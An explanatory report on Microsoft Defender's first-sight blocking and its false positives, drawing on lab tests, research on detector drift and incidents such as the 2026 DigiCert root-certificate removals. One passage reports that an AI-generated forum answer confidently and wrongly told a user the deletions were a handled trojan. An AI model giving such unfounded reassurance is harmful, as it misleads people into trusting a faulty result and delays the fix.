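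The false-positive rate matters at these volumes. Billions of queries and millions of blocks imply, very roughly, one block per thousand queries. If Defender wrongly blocked one harmless file in 10,000, it would make about 100,000 wrong blocks per billion queries, or a tenth of all blocks, while a rate of one in a million would mean about 1,000 wrong blocks, or a thousandth. All three case reports are compatible with either rate.

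Microsoft also gives no measured estimate of what would have happened without the feature. Without the hold, the Spora file would have started to run, but Defender's behaviour monitoring might have stopped it before it encrypted much. The claim that Defender protected everyone from Emotet is based on the attacks Defender recognised, so a slightly different copy that got through on another computer would be missing from the thousand.

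*Are They Real?* reports a comparison of antivirus products in real use, based on data from Defender and Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool on billions of machines. A similar comparison between PCs with block at first sight on and comparable PCs with it off would show how many infections the feature prevents, but Microsoft has not published one.

### Later figures

Microsoft does not appear to have published the share of new malware that Defender blocks at first sight, or the false-positive rate of those blocks. In March 2018 Microsoft said that Defender blocked "nearly all" new malware at first sight, but gave no number. Microsoft's current documentation uses the phrase "most new, never-before-seen threats", as did the 2017 Spora post.

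The numbers Microsoft does publish measure other things. Microsoft's *Next-gen ransomware protection with Windows 10 Creators Update* (2017) credits machine learning and behavioural analysis with 99.992% of the malware Defender blocked. That figure is a share of blocks, not a measure of accuracy, so a filter could reach it while missing half of all malware. According to Softpedia's *Windows Defender uses machine learning to block malware* (2017), Microsoft said Defender detected about 97% of malware on the PC and left 3% to the cloud. This suggests that cases like Spora were a small part of Defender's work, though the models on the PC can also block files nobody has seen before.

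Microsoft (2025) counted 4.5 million "net new malware file blocks" a day in the year to June 2025, and Microsoft (2026) counted about 4.7 million a day in the following year. The increase could come from more malware, better detection or more false alarms.

Microsoft has mostly described its false positives without giving numbers. In advice to software developers, it acknowledged that its more aggressive classifiers sometimes misclassify normal files, and called this "a very tiny occurrence" compared with the malware they correctly identify. That describes the classifiers' precision, but not the share of harmless files that Defender blocks. Microsoft has also said that machine learning is at least 20% more precise than hand-written rules, but a relative improvement means little without the starting point. As of January 2026, *Security Software False Positives* (2026), a post on text/plain,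 the personal blog of an engineer who works on Defender, explains that false positives often come from overly broad detection criteria, but gives no rate.

Microsoft said that most of the harmless files Defender wrongly flagged in one industry test were very rare, and so unlikely to affect business customers. This is less reassuring for a small company that writes its own programs than for anyone who uses only popular software. Rare files are also the ones that block at first sight has to judge.

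The rates may be missing partly because they are hard to measure. Trend Micro's *Exploring the Long Tail* found that more than 83% of the software files people downloaded over seven months were still impossible to classify as harmless or malicious two years after they first appeared. Over 69% of machines had downloaded at least one of these files. Studies of detection accuracy usually leave such files out.

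## Tests of malware detectors on files with known labels

Microsoft has not published Defender's error rates for new files. Measuring such rates requires files already sorted into harmful and harmless. Commercial testing labs, government researchers and academics have run antivirus products on such files. The typical product stopped more than 99% of malware in one test and about half in another. The choice of files and whether the products had an Internet connection probably explain most of that gap.

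### AV-Comparatives' test of March 2026

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) covers 20 antivirus products for home users, including Defender, all on their default settings. The Austrian lab used 10,000 samples of recent, widespread malware and grouped similar variants so that no single piece of malware would dominate. It scanned each sample offline and then online. It ran any sample the scans missed, still online, to see whether the product would detect it by its behaviour. A product failed on a sample if it did not prevent or reverse all the malware's changes to the system within a set time.

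Defender's results were:

| Stage | Malware stopped so far | Samples remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Scan without a connection | 89.2% | 1,080 |
| Scan with a connection | 98.1% | 190 |
| After running the rest | 99.93% | 7 |

About 890 of the 10,000 detections depended on the connection to Microsoft's cloud service. Defender was slightly below the average of 91.2% offline and above the average of 96.8% online. AV-Comparatives' *Is Microsoft Defender Enough?* treats the gap between offline and online detection as more interesting than the final protection rate. Some products depend on the cloud even more. Panda detected 56.1% of the samples offline and 88.2% online.

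A cloud connection can also reduce false positives. AV-Comparatives notes that products may raise more false alarms offline, because they cannot check a file against the vendor's online list of known harmless programs. Extra information about a file can therefore reduce both false positives and missed malware, which moving the threshold cannot do.

However, the test provides little evidence about block at first sight. The lab stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and ran the test at the beginning of March, so Microsoft had at least a month to study most of this malware. The test also represents files that arrive on USB sticks or network drives or are already on the disk, whereas block at first sight covers files from the Internet. Finally, the samples were widespread, but most malicious files appear on a single computer.

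### Three false alarms

AV-Comparatives also scanned and ran a separate set of harmless files. Defender raised 3 false alarms, compared with an average of 14. Kaspersky raised the fewest, with 2, and Panda the most, with 54.

AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) lists the name each product gave to each harmless file it flagged. Defender's three were Trojan:Win32/Yomal!rfn, Trojan:Script/Wacatac.C!ml and Trojan:Win32/Wacatac.B!ml. The ending "!ml" almost certainly marks a verdict from a machine-learning model. When Microsoft introduced new machine-learning models for suspicious behaviour and scripts, every detection name it listed for them ended in "!ml". A reply on Microsoft's community forum, in *Question behavior same malware*, gives the same explanation. Microsoft's page on malware names doesn't confirm this, because it describes endings that begin with an exclamation mark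 only as internal indicators. Learned models probably caused two of the three false alarms. The cause of the third is unclear, because none of these pages explains "!rfn".

AV-Comparatives calls its clean set representative but does not publish the set's size in the report, so readers cannot calculate the false-positive rate. Three false alarms would be a rate of 0.3% if the set held 1,000 files and 0.0003% if it held a million. The lab also counts several flagged files from the same application as one false alarm, and it drops files that no longer seem to be in use anywhere.

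The lab says that the comparison between products is what matters, and the counts support that comparison when the differences are large. A count of 3 false alarms is statistically compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 9 on similar sets. Defender's 3 is therefore not statistically distinguishable from Kaspersky's 2 or even Trend Micro's 8, but Panda's 54 clearly shows that it is more prone to false alarms.

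Panda also missed 83 malware samples, the second-highest number in the test. The trade-off between missed malware and false alarms applies to different settings of the same detector, so a product that blocks more harmless files than another doesn't necessarily catch more malware. Fortect and F-Secure come closer to being the same detector at different settings, since both use an engine from Avira and both detected 98.6% of the samples offline and 99.1% online. F-Secure ended with 2 misses and 19 false alarms, and Fortect with 5 misses and 10 false alarms. AV-Comparatives attributes such differences between products with a shared engine to settings, additional engines, lists of harmless programs and cloud services, among other things.

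Products also tend to make the same mistakes. Twelve of the 20, including Defender, raised a false alarm on some part of a package called Traceorder, and 15, not including Defender, did so on one called Thinkgrinder. Shared engines explain some of this. AV-Comparatives also complains that vendors increasingly assume a file must be malware because other vendors detect it. Several products that flag the same file may therefore be repeating one error.

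### What a false alarm does to an award

AV-Comparatives first groups products by how much malware they stopped. In the best group, a product with up to 10 false alarms receives the highest award, Advanced+. With 11 to 20 it receives Advanced, with 21 to 40 Standard, and with more than 40 only Tested, the lowest level. ESET and Microsoft each missed 7 samples, but Microsoft received Advanced+ and ESET received Advanced because it had 16 false alarms. F-Secure stopped more malware than either but did not receive Advanced+, while VIPRE received it despite missing 9 samples, with 4 false alarms.

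This scoring gives vendors a reason not to set the blocking threshold too low, which a test of detection alone would not. AV-Comparatives says that a product can easily get a high malware score if its vendor accepts false alarms. But the bands are crude, because a product with ten false alarms isn't penalized, while one with eleven drops a whole award level. In the weakest group, false alarms make no difference because every product receives the lowest award anyway.

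Vendors often argue that a false alarm should not count because hardly anyone uses the file. Microsoft has defended its own false alarms similarly. AV-Comparatives estimates how many people use each file but does not base its ratings on that estimate alone. It argues that a rule that misjudged a rare file can later misjudge a popular one, so the error reveals a fault in the detector even if it affected few people. It also rejects the excuses that a program is too new for the vendor's list of harmless software, or that no customer has complained. It says that if it accepted all such excuses, almost any harmless program could end up classed as malware.

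The lab's position makes sense for block at first sight, which mostly judges rare files, but the total harm from false alarms depends heavily on how many people use the affected programs. A test like this seldom finds a false alarm on a very popular program, because vendors usually list such programs as harmless or correct the error very quickly. The worst cases therefore appear mainly as incidents in real use.

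Defender's results also vary between tests. In AV-Comparatives' September 2025 *Malware Protection Test*, according to a table reproduced in Assistouest's *Microsoft Defender review*, Defender stopped 100% of the malware and raised 27 false alarms, enough to reduce its award by two levels on the March 2026 scale. Microsoft may have made Defender less willing to block files in the following six months, which would fit with the slightly lower protection rate. But F-Secure's false alarms also fell, from 45 to 19, and McAfee's from 46 to 14, while ESET's rose from 10 to 16. A change in the clean files could explain part of the drop in Defender's false alarms.

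### Web-based tests and later results

AV-Comparatives also tests products against malware from live web addresses, which is closer to the conditions that block at first sight was built for. In its *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), seven of 20 products, including Defender, received the highest award. According to MalwareTips forum users who quote the full results in *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*, the test had 400 cases, and Defender blocked 99% of them with no false alarms.

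Those figures imply about 4 misses in 400, compared with 7 in 10,000 in the March test. The miss rate is about 14 times as high, as one would expect if threats straight from the web are harder to recognise than month-old samples. With so few cases, though, the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.5%. The result of zero false alarms is even harder to interpret without the size of the clean set. If the set held 1,000 files, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.3% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. One forum user complained of more false alarms from Defender in this period than in the previous six months. That is only an anecdote, but he said they involved newly released software, about which a learned filter has the least information.

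In August 2026, the German lab AV-TEST gave Defender the full 6 points for protection, 5.5 for performance and 6 for usability. AV-TEST's *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies* explains that the usability score mainly reflects false positives. According to its *Test Modules under Windows*, the lab checks for these partly by visiting several hundred popular websites and partly with legitimate software. Antivirus products are especially unlikely to block popular websites by mistake, so full marks for usability are weak evidence of how often Defender wrongly blocks unfamiliar downloads.

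J-Stories' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up* reports that AV-Comparatives' July 2026 award for business products set a stricter standard, requiring at least 90% protection against malware and no false alarms on business software. Fifteen of 16 products passed, including Microsoft's. A vendor can meet the false-alarm requirement largely by keeping a good list of business programs, so passing doesn't show that the vendor's models can classify unfamiliar programs correctly.

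A consumer test from the same spring reached a much less favourable conclusion about Defender. 3DM's *16款杀软大比拼！微软Windows自带杀毒软件垫底* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a comparison of 16 Windows antivirus products that International Consumer Research and Testing organised and Hong Kong's Consumer Council published. Defender came last, with 3.5 points against 4.5 for each of the others. It lost points on ransomware because its dedicated ransomware protection is off by default, which is unrelated to false alarms. But the testers also found that Defender raised more false alarms than its competitors. The news report gives no count, so it is hard to tell how seriously this finding conflicts with AV-Comparatives' results. Both could be correct if the two labs used different clean files.

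### AI ATAC: 100,000 files and a cost for every error

A US government experiment makes possible a calculation that can't be done from AV-Comparatives' figures. *AI ATAC 1*, by Bridges, Weber and colleagues, describes a Navy-funded prize competition in which researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran eight commercial detectors on 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless files. Four vendors entered detectors that used machine learning and ran on the user's computer. The researchers added two ordinary antivirus products that relied on signatures (descriptions of known malware), a detector that examined files as they crossed a network, and a stand-alone classification algorithm. The competition's rules kept the product names secret.

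For each file and each tool, the researchers started a fresh virtual machine, delivered the file, waited about 90 seconds for the tool to react, ran the file and waited another 90 seconds. The 800,000 trials would have taken about four and a half years if run one after another, but the researchers ran some 2,000 at once, so each tool took about 15 hours.

The researchers then converted the results into a yearly cost per computer. They assumed that a computer encounters 50,000 files a year, of which 1.16% are malware, a share based on Li and colleagues' study of files on Norton users' machines. They set the cost of a missed attack at $1,000 and the cost of a false alarm at $35.05, which covers half an hour of an analyst's time and five cents of data processing. If a tool caught malware after it had started to run, the cost fell between those two amounts, depending on how long the malware had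 been running.

Bridges and colleagues do not list false-positive rates, but the rates follow from the average cost of a harmless file divided by $35.05. (The published precision figures for three of the tools seem to be in the wrong columns, so the costs are a safer starting point.) The last two columns apply the rates to the researchers' estimate of a year's files:

| Detector | Malware detected | False-positive rate | False alarms per computer per year | Precision with 1.16% malware |
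|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 (machine learning) | 44.8% | 0.39% | 193 | 57% |
| Tool 2 (machine learning) | 46.8% | 0.09% | 46 | 85% |
| Tool 3 (machine learning) | 50.6% | 0.07% | 33 | 90% |
| Tool 4 (machine learning) | 45.8% | 0.04% | 18 | 94% |
| Baseline 1 (signatures) | 48.7% | 0.01% | 5 | 98% |
| Baseline 2 (signatures) | 64.9% | 0.02% | 11 | 97% |

Bridges and colleagues describe the precision of all the tools as near perfect. It was about 99% or more on their test files, half of which were malware. When only 1.16% of files are malware, however, over 40% of Tool 1's alarms are false.

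All four machine-learning tools raised more false alarms than either signature product, but they were much better at detecting new malware. The test included about 1,000 malicious programs that nobody had seen before. The signature products caught about 4% of these, while the six detectors that used machine learning, including the network detector and the stand-alone algorithm, caught between 28% and 60%. This is good evidence for the basic idea behind block at first sight, although about 23% of the new programs were not detected by any tool.

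A signature product, Baseline 2, nevertheless cost less than the best machine-learning tool, at about $206,000 per computer per year compared with about $291,000, because most of the test malware was already public. Bridges and colleagues estimate that if 1% of malware is new, the machine-learning tools start to cost less only when a new piece can do about $35,500 of damage, compared with $1,000 for an old one.

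False alarms barely affected the ranking because each was priced at $35.05, compared with $1,000 for a miss. Tool 1 had by far the most false alarms of the six tools, but they made up only about 2% of its detection costs. It had about 11 times as many as Tool 4, yet the two ended within six dollars of each other. At these prices, the threshold formula gives a cutoff for blocking of about a 3.4% chance that a file is malware, compared with Microsoft's 2017 default of 90%.

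The $35.05 covers only the analyst, not the time lost by someone whose program has stopped working or the risk that people will switch off a product that keeps interrupting them. At $350 per false alarm, Tool 1 would cost about $55,000 a year more than Tool 4. The cost assigned to a miss is also doubtful. Bridges and colleagues concede that their totals look high, partly because the model assumes each computer is the first to encounter its malware, whereas a real product would block a file everywhere after identifying it once.

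The false-positive rates are also uncertain. The researchers took their harmless files from large software sites such as Softpedia and FileHippo, chosen because they were popular. Rare programs would probably have produced more false alarms. Nobody checked the labels, and Baseline 1's rate comes from only about 5 wrong detections among 50,000 harmless files, so a few mislabelled files could change it considerably. The tools also had no Internet connection, so they could not use a cloud check like Defender's.

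### Why one test finds 99.9% and another finds half

In *Beyond the Hype*, which predates AI ATAC, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2020) tested four commercial detectors on 3,536 files, and the detectors caught between 34% and 55% of the malware. The researchers were sceptical of the commercial labs, where such products routinely score above 99%. In one AV-TEST comparison from April 2022, 17 of 20 products received full marks for protection and the other three lost half a point, so the scores don't help a buyer choose between them.

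The AI ATAC researchers have a point, but their results don't show that antivirus products miss half of the malware people actually meet. Almost half of the malicious files in AI ATAC were web pages, text, PDFs, images and other files that aren't programs, and some tools ignored these completely. Tool 1 detected 79% of malicious Windows programs and none of the malicious PDFs, web pages or Office documents. On Windows programs alone, the six tools that ran on the user's computer caught between 59% and 86%. AV-Comparatives' offline scans, which also had no cloud to rely on, caught between 56% and 99%. These ranges overlap, so the two sets of results conflict much less when the comparison is limited to similar files and conditions. The AI ATAC researchers also made no effort to ensure that the malware would run properly, and a detector can't recognise a program by its behaviour if the program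 does nothing.

The 2020 test also had too few harmless files to measure very low false-alarm rates. It included 982, so a single false alarm would have been a rate of about 0.1%. All four tools had nearly perfect precision, but the test could not distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.05% from one of 0.005%.

### Comparing detectors at very low false-positive rates

Researchers who develop malware detectors usually report the share of malware caught at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, because malware is rare. Li and colleagues found 80 harmless files for every malicious one. At that ratio, if a detector catches 90% of malware, about 53% of the files it flags are malicious at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 92% at 0.1%.

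Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, show how much the choice of false-positive rate can matter. They took descriptions of about 118,000 Windows programs, kept a tenth for testing, and trained two common types of model on the rest: a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between harmful and harmless examples, and a set of 1,000 decision trees. At a false-positive rate of 1%, both caught a large share of the malware in the test files from the same period. At 0.1%, the support vector machine's detection rate dropped considerably, an important difference between the models that a comparison at 1% alone would have missed.

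Ponte and colleagues also found that adding hand-written rules to a learned detector can make very low false-positive rates impossible to reach. Commercial products generally combine learned models with such rules, which look for particular patterns in a file. The researchers collected about 2,700 public rules and placed them in front of the models, so that a file was blocked as soon as any rule matched it. The rules wrongly matched 0.96% of the harmless files in one test set and 0.89% in another. Even a perfect model could not bring the system's false-positive rate below these rates, because changing the model's threshold does not unblock files that the rules have already blocked.

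Some of these errors may be disputes about labels. Among them, the researchers found legitimate installers for the Python programming language, but also "grayware" (unwanted software that is not clearly malicious) and files that a few antivirus products had flagged. The commercial signature products in AI ATAC had false-positive rates of 0.01% and 0.02%, so signature rules can get well below 1%. Vendors can remove bad rules, and they presumably test their rules on far more harmless files than people who write free public rules do.

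EMBER2024, a public dataset that Joyce and colleagues released in 2025, addresses another weakness of such comparisons, that much of the malware in them is easy to detect. It describes more than 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. Besides the ordinary test files, it has a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that a group of antivirus products initially failed to detect. Joyce and colleagues' classifiers did markedly worse on this set than on the ordinary files. The challenge set is arguably more relevant to first-sight blocking, since a learned filter adds the most protection where existing methods have failed. But it isn't representative of new malware in general, because it leaves out every new file that the antivirus products caught at once.

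### Old files, new files and drift

The age of the files can inflate a detector's score even when all the labels are correct. Suppose a new malware family appears in March and has 1,000 variants by June. A researcher who pools all the files and picks a fifth of them at random for testing will train the model on about 800 variants and test it on the other 200. The model will probably do well, because it was trained on close relatives of every test file. A detector in use in March would have had no such examples.

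*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that this mistake was common in research on Android malware. It re-evaluated three published classifiers using 129,000 apps from a three-year period. Earlier papers had reported F1 scores (an average of precision and detection rate that falls closer to the lower of the two) of up to 0.99, where the maximum is 1. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained the classifiers only on apps older than those in the test, the scores fell substantially.

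TESSERACT sets out three conditions for a fair test. Every training file must be older than every test file. The harmful and harmless files must come from the same period, because otherwise a model can learn to tell old software from new instead of harmful from harmless. The test set must also contain a realistic share of malware, because that share affects measures such as the F1 score. In AI ATAC, where half of the files were malicious, Tool 1's F1 score was 0.62. It would fall to about 0.50 if 1.16% of the files were malicious and the error rates stayed the same.

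Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs as the files a detector scans become less like those it was trained on. To measure it, Ponte and colleagues trained two models, one using decision trees and the other a support vector machine, mainly on files from January 2022. They then tested both on files from April, three months later. Both caught less of the April malware than of the malware from the training period, though the size of the drop depended on the type of model. The decision trees still worked well at very low false-positive rates, but the support vector machine worked well only at a rate of 1%.

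The hand-written rules, however, did better on the later test set, catching 34% of the malware compared with 23% in the earlier one. The rules may have suited the families that were common in April, or some of them may have been written after those families appeared. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their comparison. They had too few harmless files, so they added some from the later period to the training data, which breaks TESSERACT's first condition and may have inflated the models' results on the April files.

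Their results may also be optimistic because a detection rate "at 1% false positives" on the April files assumes a threshold that exactly 1% of April's harmless files exceed. A company that set its threshold in January would learn its April false-positive rate only in April, and the rate could be higher or lower than 1%. Harmless software changes too, as developers adopt new tools for building and compressing their programs. To keep the rate steady, the company needs a constant supply of new files that it knows to be harmless, but new files have the least certain labels.

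Retraining the model has the same requirement. AV-Comparatives lets every product download its latest updates before a test, so its results include the vendor's work to keep up with new malware. Tests of a research model that nobody retrains show how a detector performs without that work. Attackers also alter malware to get past detectors, which can make accuracy fall faster than ordinary change would.

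## False alarms in the field and how they were repaired

A false alarm on something that nearly every computer has can disrupt many machines within hours. Defender raised such a false alarm in spring 2026, after a break-in at another company.

### Two missing root certificates

DigiCert sells digital certificates, which websites and software makers use to prove who they are. Developers use code-signing certificates to sign programs, so that Windows can check who published a program and whether anyone has altered it since. Windows trusts a certificate if it traces back to one of the root certificates stored on the PC. If a root disappears, the programs and connections that depend on it may fail.

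According to Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert certificates as malware*, attackers got into two of the DigiCert support team's computers in early April 2026, using a ZIP file disguised as a customer's screenshot. Badly configured security software on one of the computers failed to stop the attack. The attackers obtained codes for code-signing certificates, and criminals used some of these certificates to sign malware. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates. Microsoft then added detections to Defender for malware signed with the certificates, but these detections wrongly flagged DigiCert certificates as malware.

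Microsoft added the detections in an update on 30 April, under the name Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha. They also matched two DigiCert root certificates that had been in Windows for years. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* points out that neither root had been part of the break-in. Defender removed the certificates from some computers. A log that Hussain (2026) posted on Microsoft's forum in *'Cerdigent' high-severity malware was detected* shows Defender's process deleting both entries from the Windows registry.

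Some administrators spent hours investigating failed services before they found the cause. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that some organisations, believing the alarm, rebuilt whole systems to remove a trojan that was not there. Microsoft does not appear to have published how many computers were affected, though nearly every Windows machine has the two certificates and so could have been.

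DigiCert's statement, *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* (Hanspal, 2026), attributes the false alarm to an error in Microsoft's detection logic, which Microsoft had confirmed. Underhill calls the logic overly broad. Notebookcheck adds that the logic matched the certificates' hashes. A hash normally identifies one exact item, so the roots may have been put on a list meant for the stolen certificates. The cause looks like a faulty signature, and none of these accounts attributes the error to a learned model. The "!dha" at the end of the detection's name doesn't settle whether one was involved, because Microsoft describes that suffix only as an internal category.

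The repair took either a few hours or about three days, depending on when the false alarms began. Notebookcheck reports that they began on 30 April, but iTnews links the removals to Defender update 1.449.425.0, only five version numbers before the corrected one, 1.449.430.0. Sandlund (2026) asked about the alarm on Microsoft's forum at 11:33 UTC on 3 May, in *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha*, and a volunteer moderator named the corrected version at 15:14. The detection may have gone out on 30 April and begun to match the roots only after a later change.

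Meanwhile, Hussain got bad advice on Microsoft's forum. Less than 20 seconds after he posted his question, an AI-generated answer told him that the deletions were expected and that Defender had dealt with a trojan. After 44 minutes, another user compared the certificate's fingerprint with DigiCert's published list and concluded that the alarm was probably false.

The corrected update also restored the certificates automatically. Administrators who restrict updates had to check the certificates by hand. Notebookcheck reports that some users still saw the alarm on a later version, 1.449.446.0.

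### Deleted shortcuts and a quarantined system file

Repairs had been harder in January 2023, when Defender deleted shortcuts from the Start menu, desktop and taskbar of many business computers. Microsoft's account, *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), traces the deletions to the rule "Block Win32 API calls from Office macro", which is meant to stop malicious macros from using Windows functions to do damage. After an update on 13 January, it wrongly matched shortcut files. Only customers who had set the rule to block were affected. In audit mode, a rule only records what it would have blocked, so Microsoft told customers to switch to that mode until it had corrected the error.

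Microsoft had a corrected update ready by the next day, but it didn't restore the deleted shortcuts. Administrators had to run a script to do that, and at first it could recreate shortcuts only for what Microsoft called a significant subset of the affected programs. Within ten days the script had reached version 5.0, which could also recover shortcuts from Windows backup copies. ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update* reports that some users wrote their own fixes because they had trouble with Microsoft's. The programs were still installed, so people could open them in other ways, but a large company had to repair thousands of PCs.

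McAfee, another antivirus company, made a much more damaging mistake on 21 April 2010. It released an update whose signature for the virus W32/Wecorl.a also matched svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs in order to run. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, McAfee's program blocked or quarantined the file. Krebs on Security (2010) collected reports of computers that restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. McAfee withdrew the update from its servers for business customers within about five hours.

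By then many companies could not reach the damaged machines over the network. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that McAfee's tool for updating all of a company's computers at once had spread the bad signature faster, but could not undo it because the affected computers had lost their connections. Someone had to go to each one, install a small file that suppressed the false detection, and restore svchost.exe from quarantine.

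McAfee blamed a recent change to its testing environment. 404 Tech Support (2010), drawing on what McAfee's chief executive and a visiting engineer said, reports that an engineer had altered the environment to match that of a government defence customer and nobody had changed it back, so the tests did not reveal the problem. The signature was also not specific enough.

McAfee refused to say how many computers were affected, but said it was less than half of one per cent of its business customers. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reports that statement and puts McAfee's business users at 60 million. Half a per cent of those users is 300,000, which was also the highest outside guess. The article quotes the head of a technology company, who estimated about 30 minutes of manual work per PC. At that rate, repairing 300,000 PCs would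 have taken 150,000 hours. McAfee offered to reimburse customers for reasonable repair costs, but apparently not for lost business.

Microsoft had another mass false alarm in September 2026, when the part of Defender that checks links in email and Teams messages blocked links to Google Search for about seven and a half hours. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* reports that Microsoft attributed this to inaccurate behaviour in its threat-detection process and began a review of how it classifies the reputation of web addresses. Microsoft's explanation is too vague to show whether a learned model was responsible.

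| Date | What the product wrongly flagged | What failed | What the repair required |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | A Windows system file | A signature, and the testing meant to catch its errors | A new signature, and often a visit to each PC |
| January 2023 | Shortcuts | A rule against a type of macro behaviour | An update, then scripts that restored some shortcuts |
| April–May 2026 | Two root certificates | Detection logic, probably a signature | An update, which also restored the certificates |
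| September 2026 | Links to Google Search | The classification of web addresses, by unknown means | A correction on Microsoft's side |

A different threshold would not have prevented the first three false alarms. Thresholds matter for uncertain detections, and these products matched the items with full confidence. Wider testing before release might have stopped all three, since svchost.exe, shortcuts and DigiCert's root certificates are on nearly every Windows machine. Releasing each update to a small share of customers first would at least have limited the damage.

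The harm from a wrong block also depends on what the product does to the item. People could use the Google links again as soon as Microsoft corrected the error. Deleting or quarantining a file does more harm, especially if the computer needs that file to receive the correction. In the threshold formula, F should therefore be higher for a product that deletes files than for one that only refuses to open them.

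### Blocks on rare software

Mass false alarms end quickly because thousands of people complain on the same day. A false alarm on a program with 50 users may produce one complaint or none. Learned models cause at least some of these false alarms, and Microsoft has admitted that its more aggressive classifiers do.

Microsoft's advice to developers also lists practices that make a harmless program look suspicious, including scrambling the code to hide how it works, compressing it with an obscure tool, installing the program in an unusual folder and giving files misleading names. Defender may also rate a program as less trustworthy if it installs other software with a bad reputation or often appears on the same machines as such software. Some of these practices have legitimate uses. For example, a small developer might scramble code to make a paid program harder to copy.

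Much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the developer, who loses sales and spends time sorting out the problem. Users also suffer, because they have to do without the program or decide for themselves whether to trust it over their antivirus software. Large companies face the same errors but can deal with them more easily, since their programs soon become familiar and they have staff who know whom to contact.

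In *Official route to request Defender detection review* (2026), a developer posting as VectorRoute describes a case from 24 November 2026. Defender had quarantined two newly compiled programs as Trojan:Win32/Linkury before anyone had tried to run them. Other builds of the same software had passed, including one that Defender scanned with the same version of its detection data. The developer wanted to appeal, but Microsoft's portal requires a copy of the file, and the only copies were in quarantine. Windows technical support said such reviews were outside its scope and suggested asking on the forum.

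The only reply on the forum suggested rebuilding the program from the same source code on a separate test machine and submitting the new file if Defender flagged it again. That is sensible advice, but a lot of work for someone who may have done nothing wrong. The developer was careful not to claim that the alarm was false, because although a comparison of the builds had found no malicious change, a third-party component could have been compromised. It's also unclear whether a learned model was involved, since the detection name lacks the "!ml" ending that seems to mark one.

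### Signing, reputation and appeals

Developers can reduce the risk of a false alarm by signing their programs, which gives Defender's cloud models more information. AI companies use the same idea when they relax their filters for users whose identity they have verified.

Signing has become fairly cheap. *How to code-sign Windows apps, including an automation script* (Ludosanu, 2026) describes a Microsoft service that costs $9.99 a month, or about $120 a year, for up to 5,000 signatures a month. The identity check takes between a day and a week. This is trivial for a company, but someone who gives away a free program may well object to paying Microsoft every year to avoid its warnings.

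A signature doesn't guarantee that the warnings will stop, because Windows also considers reputation. Its SmartScreen feature can interrupt the download or opening of a program just because few people have used it. text/plain distinguishes this warning from a verdict that the file is malicious, and notes that users can often click past it. The warnings should fade as a harmless program becomes better known, but they also discourage people from downloading it, so a program with few users can stay unfamiliar for a long time. Until 2020, developers could avoid the wait by buying a more expensive certificate with stricter identity checks, which immediately gave them a good reputation with SmartScreen.

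Reputation also passes between a certificate and the files signed with it. If Defender classes one file as malware, the certificate loses reputation, and so do all the other files signed with it. Microsoft does this to stop criminals from exploiting someone else's good reputation, and it advises developers not to share certificates. For an honest developer, however, one false alarm can lead to several more. As the DigiCert break-in showed, attackers can also get hold of certificates, so a filter that trusted every signed file would miss some malware.

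If Defender blocks a harmless program, its developer or a user can submit the file to Microsoft, whose researchers review it and remove the detection if they agree that the file is harmless. Users who can't wait can restore the file from quarantine, allow it in the Windows Security app, or exclude its folder from scanning. These remedies work immediately, but they rely on the user being right that the file is safe. Excluding a folder is particularly risky because malware that later lands there also escapes the scan. *Security Software False Positives* urges extreme care before concluding that an alarm is false, because attackers work hard to make their files look legitimate.

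### Correcting a detector without retraining it

Appeals work slowly when a model keeps making the same kind of mistake. Raff, Filar and Holt (2020), in *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives*, studied a detector for malicious macros in Office documents that businesses were already using. It repeatedly flagged documents from two commercial finance tools that customers considered essential. Approving a document by its hash helped little, because the hash changes whenever somebody saves the document. Retraining the model for everyone could take weeks or months, and some customers did not want to share the documents.

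The researchers collected 58 of these documents, which several successive versions of the detector had misclassified. Their scores ranged from near 0% to near 100%, so a threshold high enough to allow them all would have let through almost everything.

Their solution was to let each customer correct a local copy of a model. A neural network first turns the macro's code into a list of numbers, x. The detector multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, s, and it flags the document if s is above zero. When a user marks a flagged document as harmless, the software changes the weights, w, as follows:

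new w = w − (1 + s) × x / ‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in x. The change brings the document's score to exactly −1, so the detector now allows it. Of all the changes that would lower the score that far, this one alters the weights the least. Documents with similar numbers also get lower scores, so one correction can fix a group of false alarms.

People who train models this way normally limit the size of each change, because one wrongly labelled example could do a lot of damage. Raff and colleagues removed the limit so that a user's correction would take effect immediately, and added a safety check instead. The vendor sorts its training documents into 1,024 groups and gives customers only a summary of each group. The software uses these summaries to estimate how much a correction would reduce the detector's overall accuracy, and can warn the user or refuse the correction.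 When the researchers deliberately supplied wrong labels, the estimates closely tracked the real damage.

They compared this method with the original detector, which used decision trees, and with ordinary gradient training, which makes smaller changes after each error. The detection rates below come from a separate test on 276,921 documents, with each detector set to a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. For the last column, they presented the 58 documents one at a time, corrected the model after each error, and averaged the results over 200 random orders:

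| Detector | Malware caught before corrections | Of the 58 documents, wrongly flagged without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decision trees | 99.7% | 100% | Cannot be corrected this way |
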